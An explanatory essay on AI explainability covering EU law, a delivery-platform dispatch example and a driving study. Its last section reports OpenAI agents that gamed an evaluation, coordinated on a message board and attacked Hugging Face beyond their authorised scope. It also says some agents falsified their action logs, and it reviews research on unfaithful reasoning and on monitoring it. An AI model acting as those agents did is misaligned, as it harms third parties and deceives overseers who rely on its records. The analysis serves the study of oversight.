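| 13 | The organisation using the system gets instructions and can interpret its output | A reason, for the organisation |
| 14 | People can oversee the system, override it and stop it | Someone able to intervene |
| 86 | On request, a person affected by a decision gets a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | A reason, for the person affected |

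Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in that it also covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output. But it applies only to Annex III uses other than critical infrastructure, and only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. So it probably wouldn't help a sepsis patient whose doctor had followed an AI's advice, since such a system would normally count as a medical device under Annex I.

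Articles 12 to 14 were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amends the Act, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The three articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products.

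The Omnibus changes neither Article 86 nor the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation seems to apply already. However, this right covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postpones the rules that define them, along with others. Someone who relies on Article 86 before December 2027 may be told that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

High-risk systems already on the market when the new rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It isn't obvious how the exemption applies to an RL agent that keeps learning, because its policy may become quite different even if its designers don't change the reward or network structure.

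### A delivery rider who gets fewer jobs

Suppose a delivery platform uses an RL policy to assign orders to riders, and one rider, Nadia, is offered 31 jobs in a week instead of her usual 45. Using RL doesn't exempt the platform from the GDPR. Its system would also probably fall under Annex III of the EU AI Act, which includes systems that allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives riders a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

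Judging by the Court's ruling, the law seems to call for something like this:

> Last week we offered you 31 jobs, compared with 45 the week before. Our software used your location, your vehicle, the hours you were logged in and how often you had accepted offers. The number fell mainly because you turned down 36 of the 180 jobs we offered you in the four weeks before. If you had turned down 12, we would have offered you about 41 jobs last week. The rest of the drop is due to fewer orders in your area. You can ask the dispatch manager to review this.

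Nadia could understand this explanation and contest it. The platform's difficulty would be to make sure it was true.

In credit scoring there is one refusal to explain, but Nadia's 14 missing jobs are the result of hundreds of separate choices. Losing nearly a third of her work may well count as a significant effect, while losing one job probably would not. Each choice may also have a different reason. Consider one order and two riders, with these invented estimates:

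| | This delivery | Later deliveries | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer it to Nadia | 6 | 50 | 56 |
| Offer it to Ben | 5 | 52 | 57 |

The policy gives the order to Ben, although Nadia is closer to the restaurant and would deliver the food sooner. Nadia is the only rider near a stadium where a match is about to end, and the policy has learned that keeping a rider there is worthwhile. If the match goes to extra time, she waits without getting an order.

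In this case, Nadia loses the job because of orders that don't exist yet, not because of her acceptance rate. Nobody could tell from the estimates of 50 and 52 that the stadium was involved. The platform could split the estimates by time, as Towers and colleagues did with their drone, and find that the advantage of choosing Ben comes about half an hour later, but someone would still have to work out why. The explanation would also involve Ben's location, which is his personal data, so a regulator or a court might have to decide how much of it Nadia may see.

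The counterfactual in the letter is even harder to calculate. With a credit score, the company can change one number and run the formula again. But if Nadia had accepted one more job on Monday, she and Ben would have been in different places for the next order, and every later choice might have changed too. To calculate the figure of 41 jobs, the platform would have to simulate the whole city, including how other riders would have reacted. The figure would then depend on the simulation's accuracy, and the true number could be well above or below 41.

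If the platform trains the policy further every night, the version that made Monday's decisions no longer exists on Friday, when Nadia asks about them. An explanation based on Friday's version would not describe the procedure "actually applied". Article 12 requires logs of events, but it doesn't clearly require the platform to keep every version of the policy.

The advice implied by the counterfactual may also go out of date. Nadia might accept every offer for a month and then find that the policy now gives more weight to something else. If the policy has wrongly learned that she is unreliable, it will offer her fewer jobs, and she will have fewer chances to correct the estimate. If the software sometimes chooses at random in order to learn, the true explanation for a lost job may be that the platform was experimenting.

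The platform could still make its decisions explainable by updating the policy weekly and storing each version, or by using a small decision tree. It might lose some efficiency, as the cooking agents did when researchers replaced a neural network with a readable tree. But since the Court does not accept complexity as an excuse, a platform that can't explain its policy may have to change it.

### Asking people who broke the rules

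An explanation that satisfies the law may still not help anyone work out who is to blame. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues tested this with 101 people in *Towards Accountability*, and Omeiza's thesis describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. The participants, all living in the UK, looked at sequences of pictures of a self-driving car in 24 situations, some ordinary and others involving a near miss, a collision or an emergency vehicle.

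The pictures had captions that explained what the car did, and each participant saw only one kind of caption. Suppose a car pulls out of a side road and the self-driving car stops. The captions would be roughly as follows:

- **What:** "We are stopping."
- **Why:** "We stopped because a car pulled out of the side road without giving way."
- **Why not:** "We can't continue because a car unexpectedly pulled out of the side road. Cars on a side road must give way to cars on the main road."
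- **What if:** "If we continue, we will hit the other car."

Participants then answered 30 multiple-choice questions about situations shown without captions. Ten questions asked who had or had not broken the road rules, ten asked what the car would do next, and ten asked which statement fitted the situation. The table shows the results, with p-values for the comparison between each group and the "why not" group:

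| | Why not | Why | What if | What |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 27 | 24 | 26 |
| Correct answers, out of 30 | 20.2 | 17.8 | 15.5 | 16.1 |
| Who broke the rules | best | p = .007 | p < .001 | p = .01 |
| What the car will do next | best | p = .04 | p = .04 | p = .01 |
| Rating of the explanations, out of 5 | 3.34 | 3.83 | 3.25 | 2.83 |

People who had read the contrastive "why not" captions were therefore best at identifying who had broken the rules. Winikoff cites the study as showing that contrastive explanations helped people assign accountability for a collision or near miss, although their understanding did not differ significantly from that of people given "why" explanations. The thesis, however, doesn't limit the accountability questions to collisions and near misses, and it reports that the "why not" group did better than the "why" group at predicting the car's actions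 and in situations with emergency vehicles (p < .001).

The thesis reports no significant difference between the two groups over the whole quiz. But the "why not" group answered 2.4 more questions correctly on average, and a standard calculation from the reported means and spreads gives a p-value of about .10 after correcting for the number of comparisons. With about 25 people per group, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two kinds of explanation led to equal understanding.

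The contrastive form of the "why not" captions may not have caused their advantage. For near misses and collisions, the "why not" template required the researchers to state the road rule emphatically, while the "why" template only required them to mention the offence. The "what" and "what if" templates included no rules at all. British participants had rules to learn, because the cars drove on the right and some road signs were new to them. The captions that stated those rules most clearly should therefore have helped most with questions about who had broken them. Stating the same rule in both the "why" and "why not" captions would have separated the effect of the contrast from the effect of the content.

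Participants rated the "why" captions highest, so they again preferred an explanation that helped them less. Their trust in self-driving cars did not improve, and changes in trust were unrelated to quiz scores (correlation .04). The researchers wrote the captions by hand, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learned driving policy could produce explanations that work as well.

### Where the blame goes

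In every collision that participants saw, another road user had broken the rules, so those who learned to blame the other driver were answering correctly. The template for "why not" captions about collisions required the researchers to state why the self-driving car was in the right. A manufacturer that used the same template after a real accident would have to state why its car was in the right, whether or not it was at fault.

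The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can likewise absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

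Explanations could make this worse. Suppose the platform's dispatch manager sees "Nadia: low acceptance rate" next to a decision and can override it. If Nadia complains, the platform can say the manager saw the reason and let the decision stand. But a manager who oversees 300 offers an hour has 12 seconds for each, and may not know that the policy is keeping Nadia near the stadium. Article 14 is meant to give people real control over such systems, but it also ensures that there is a person who can be blamed for their decisions.

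One reply is that explanations can protect operators too. A manager might be able to use a log to show that a warning arrived only two seconds before the software made the offer, or that the screen displayed the wrong reason. Another is that an explanation can go beyond the last decision to include the reward, the data and the people who chose them, which would direct attention to the platform's managers and engineers. The Court of Justice case gives this second reply some support, because the company that had calculated the score had the duty to explain. Both replies depend on what the explanation covers, and a company that writes its own has an interest in leaving out its own choices. The driving experiment can't settle the matter, because it had no human operator and covered only the question of which road user had broken the rules.

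Critics also object that explanations can make a bad decision look reasonable. "You turned down too many offers" sounds fair, and Nadia might accept it even if the real cause was a fault in training that made the policy avoid her part of the city. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" also sounded fair, but it did not explain why a customer with an apparently very good score was refused.

However, the same case shows why a questionable explanation can be better than none. The company had committed itself to an account of its decision, so the Vienna court could see that the account didn't match the refusal. Nadia couldn't make such a check alone, because she sees only her own offers. But a regulator with the platform's logs and a copy of the policy could change her acceptance rate, rerun the same decisions and see whether she would have got the jobs.

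## Written reasoning as an explanation: the inquiry into OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in

Before it acts, an agent built on a large language model writes out what it is trying to do and how. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes this chain of thought as a kind of "thinking aloud". It gives people written reasoning to read as well as numbers, whereas the reasons behind a delivery platform's policy have to be reconstructed from numbers alone. In August 2026, investigators used the agents' chains of thought to find out why hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

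### How training produces the reasoning

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from large amounts of text. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, including the task, the reasoning and the results of any commands the agent has run. The action is the next token, which may be part of the reasoning, a command or the final answer. A grader, usually a program or another model, gives a reward for the finished work.

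DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, learned to reason with a method called group relative policy optimization, in which the model attempts each task several times. In simplified form, attempt i gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in four succeeds and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful attempt scores about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Training then makes every token of the successful attempt more likely. A sentence of reasoning can therefore become more common because it appeared in a successful attempt, whether or not it described what led to the success.

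Chain of thought still looks like the explanation that earlier RL agents lacked. It is in plain language, it comes before the act, and the network that acts also writes it. The network uses its earlier reasoning to produce each new token, so the text can influence the action, unlike a post-hoc explanation. But the text does not show the calculation behind each token. The written reasoning is only one influence on what a language model does, whereas the reward bars in the tank game were the numbers that determined the agent's move.

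### What the agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It intended the agents to work alone and without open internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another on an improvised message board, and then attacked Hugging Face.

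OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

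Judging by the agents' actions alone, an investigator might have concluded that they wanted to steal the answers. Their reasoning pointed to something else. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers that the test required. But they expected the scorer, the program that marks the test, to read the record of their work as well and reject any answer they had not found in the intended way. They hoped to learn at Hugging Face how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents were acting on a mistake, which would have been hard to discover without their reasoning and messages. (Words such as "wanted" and "expected" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote and then did.)

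METR used AI software to label the reasons given by the 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Each agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' work | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
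| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two figures are too close to show which reason mattered more, so the software also assigned each agent a primary motive. This was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these labels carefully and warns that the two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might have wanted the records to learn about the scorer. The 100 agents may also differ from those that joined earlier or later.

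OpenAI's report, published on the same day, instead describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". In both reports, the agents were trying to pass without doing the task as intended, but the reports differ on what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. The agents' behaviour before the attack fits METR's account better. From the evening of 9 July until the attack, most of the activity on the board was about ways to deceive or tamper with the evaluation. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information about the scorer for the others, which would make little sense if each was mainly looking for its own solution.

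The evidence that the agents knew they were breaking the rules is clearer. One wrote that the user had authorised it to attack only the test's own server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

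OpenAI also reviewed the written reasoning and actions in millions of training and test runs, and found that cheating had increased during the training that led to the research model. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. METR's investigation did not cover training, so this part of the explanation for the incident still depends on OpenAI's own account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour.

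### A record that nobody can read whole

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading all the transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years, even if each were only one million tokens long.

Short passages were not always clear either. The agents often wrote in clipped notes, such as "Main risk team wanted wait … but consensus GO". They also developed their own vocabulary, such as "poisoned" for an agent that had already seen its answer in a way it expected the scorer to punish. METR at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and learned only on its third visit that it was an agent's name. The report marks some paraphrases as uncertain because the investigators did not know what the agent meant.

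The investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol:

1. It searched the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents.
2. It listed the most relevant entries, explained their context and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
3. Further copies of the model read the top-rated entries and a random selection of others, and wrote up their conclusions.
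4. The investigators read what they could of these write-ups and checked selected passages themselves.

The write-ups came to well over a thousand pages, and METR could spend little time on some of the twelve searches. The software left a large amount of data out of one draft figure and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When an agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, the software's account did not make the deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but "cannot rule out" that there were some.

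METR could be more confident that it had the right transcripts. It chose 100 messages at random, traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them, and believes that six more came from agents in its collection. Its earlier drafts had relied on about 285 transcripts, which contained only around 30% of the agents' activity. A short, clear summary that was faithful to those transcripts could still have left out important events. The investigators learned only on their third visit, when they had the fuller set, that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions.

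About 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries, all apparently small tests of ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, so the two reports may describe different logs. METR found no sign that agents had tampered with their reasoning, and OpenAI says the agents were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about their attempts to deceive. In these cases, the reasoning was a better guide than the record of actions. However, METR looked for agents that wrote about manipulating their reasoning, so it could have missed an agent that did so without writing about it.

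The public sees even less of the reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed METR to publish only thirty passages word for word, so METR paraphrased others. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that OpenAI's own report contains almost no reasoning in the models' words. In a forum discussion of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader argued that a neutral investigator needs more access and full editorial independence.

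In a thread archived by The Code, one investigator claims a "pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' reasoning on some important topics, including whether they knew that their conduct was unwanted. That level of confidence seems about right, because a pattern across hundreds of agents can hold despite many errors in individual summaries, as long as the errors don't all lean the same way. The software's bias toward the agents' point of view is worrying because it would probably make many agents look better than they were.

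### Hints that changed the answer

All of this assumes that the reasoning is at least roughly faithful. Researchers test this by planting hints. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model switches to C. The hint presumably changed the answer, so faithful reasoning should mention it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the best-known experiment of this kind, by Chen and colleagues (2025). When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned this in less than 2% of cases. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints as well. A model may answer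 "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, and give a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but were not entirely faithful.

Those models are now old. Young tested DeepSeek-R1 again, along with 11 other models whose parameters are publicly available, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size made little difference, but the kind of hint mattered a lot:

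| Source of the suggested answer | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| What the grading program expects | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These results don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure, but he attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) shows how much the definition matters. Three ways of marking the same 10,276 cases gave 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%, and the results for one model differed by 30.6 percentage points. By all three measures, the reasoning left out the hint in at least one case in six.

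People who read only the final answer learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword search of 10,506 similar cases, which found that in 55.4% of them the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither mentioned it.

The models usually acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules but often left out social influences, such as an expert's opinion. If OpenAI's agents were similar, their written reasoning would be a fairly good guide to whether they knew they were cheating, but it might understate how much they simply followed one another. This is speculative, because answering a multiple-choice question is very different from working for days among hundreds of other agents.

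### Why developers keep graders from seeing the reasoning

Penalising an agent for writing about cheating can teach it to cheat without writing about it. Suppose a task is impossible, a passing result earns 1 point, and the grader subtracts 2 points if the reasoning mentions cheating. An agent that honestly gives up gets 0 points, one that cheats and writes about it gets −1, and one that cheats without writing about it gets 1. Training would then favour the third agent's behaviour. Without the penalty, cheating still earns 1 point, but an agent gains nothing by leaving it out of its reasoning, so developers can find the cheating and correct the task or the grader.

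Traders Union's *OpenAI discloses accidental chain of thought grading affecting released AI models* reports that OpenAI avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring. The company also disclosed that graders had accidentally seen some of the reasoning of models it later released. METR suggests that training without such penalties may be why the agents put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

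### Useful evidence, or an explanation?

Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning may remain highly informative for monitoring even when it is incomplete. A monitor needs only reasoning that tends to reveal dangerous behaviour, not a full account of the model's calculations. An agent with a long and difficult task also has more need to write down its plans than a model that can take an answer from a hint without working anything out. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it made this claim after studying the incident, and a monitor's value also depends on how many false alarms staff have to investigate.

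The other view is that written reasoning should not count as an explanation until someone has checked it independently. Young warns that reasoning which omits real influences gives monitors "a false sense of security". He describes how Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether its answer changed. The answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

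The appropriate standard depends on the use. A monitor may need only one revealing sentence to raise an alarm, and staff can investigate before they decide what to do. An account of why 700 agents attacked a company needs stronger support, especially if people will use it to assign blame or change how they train the next model. METR provided some of that support by comparing the agents' reasoning with their messages and actions.

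A more direct test would be to run the agents again and tell half of them that the scorer checks only the final answer. If the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer, far fewer in that half should attack it. METR could have tried this only with GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had locked away the research model behind most of the attack.
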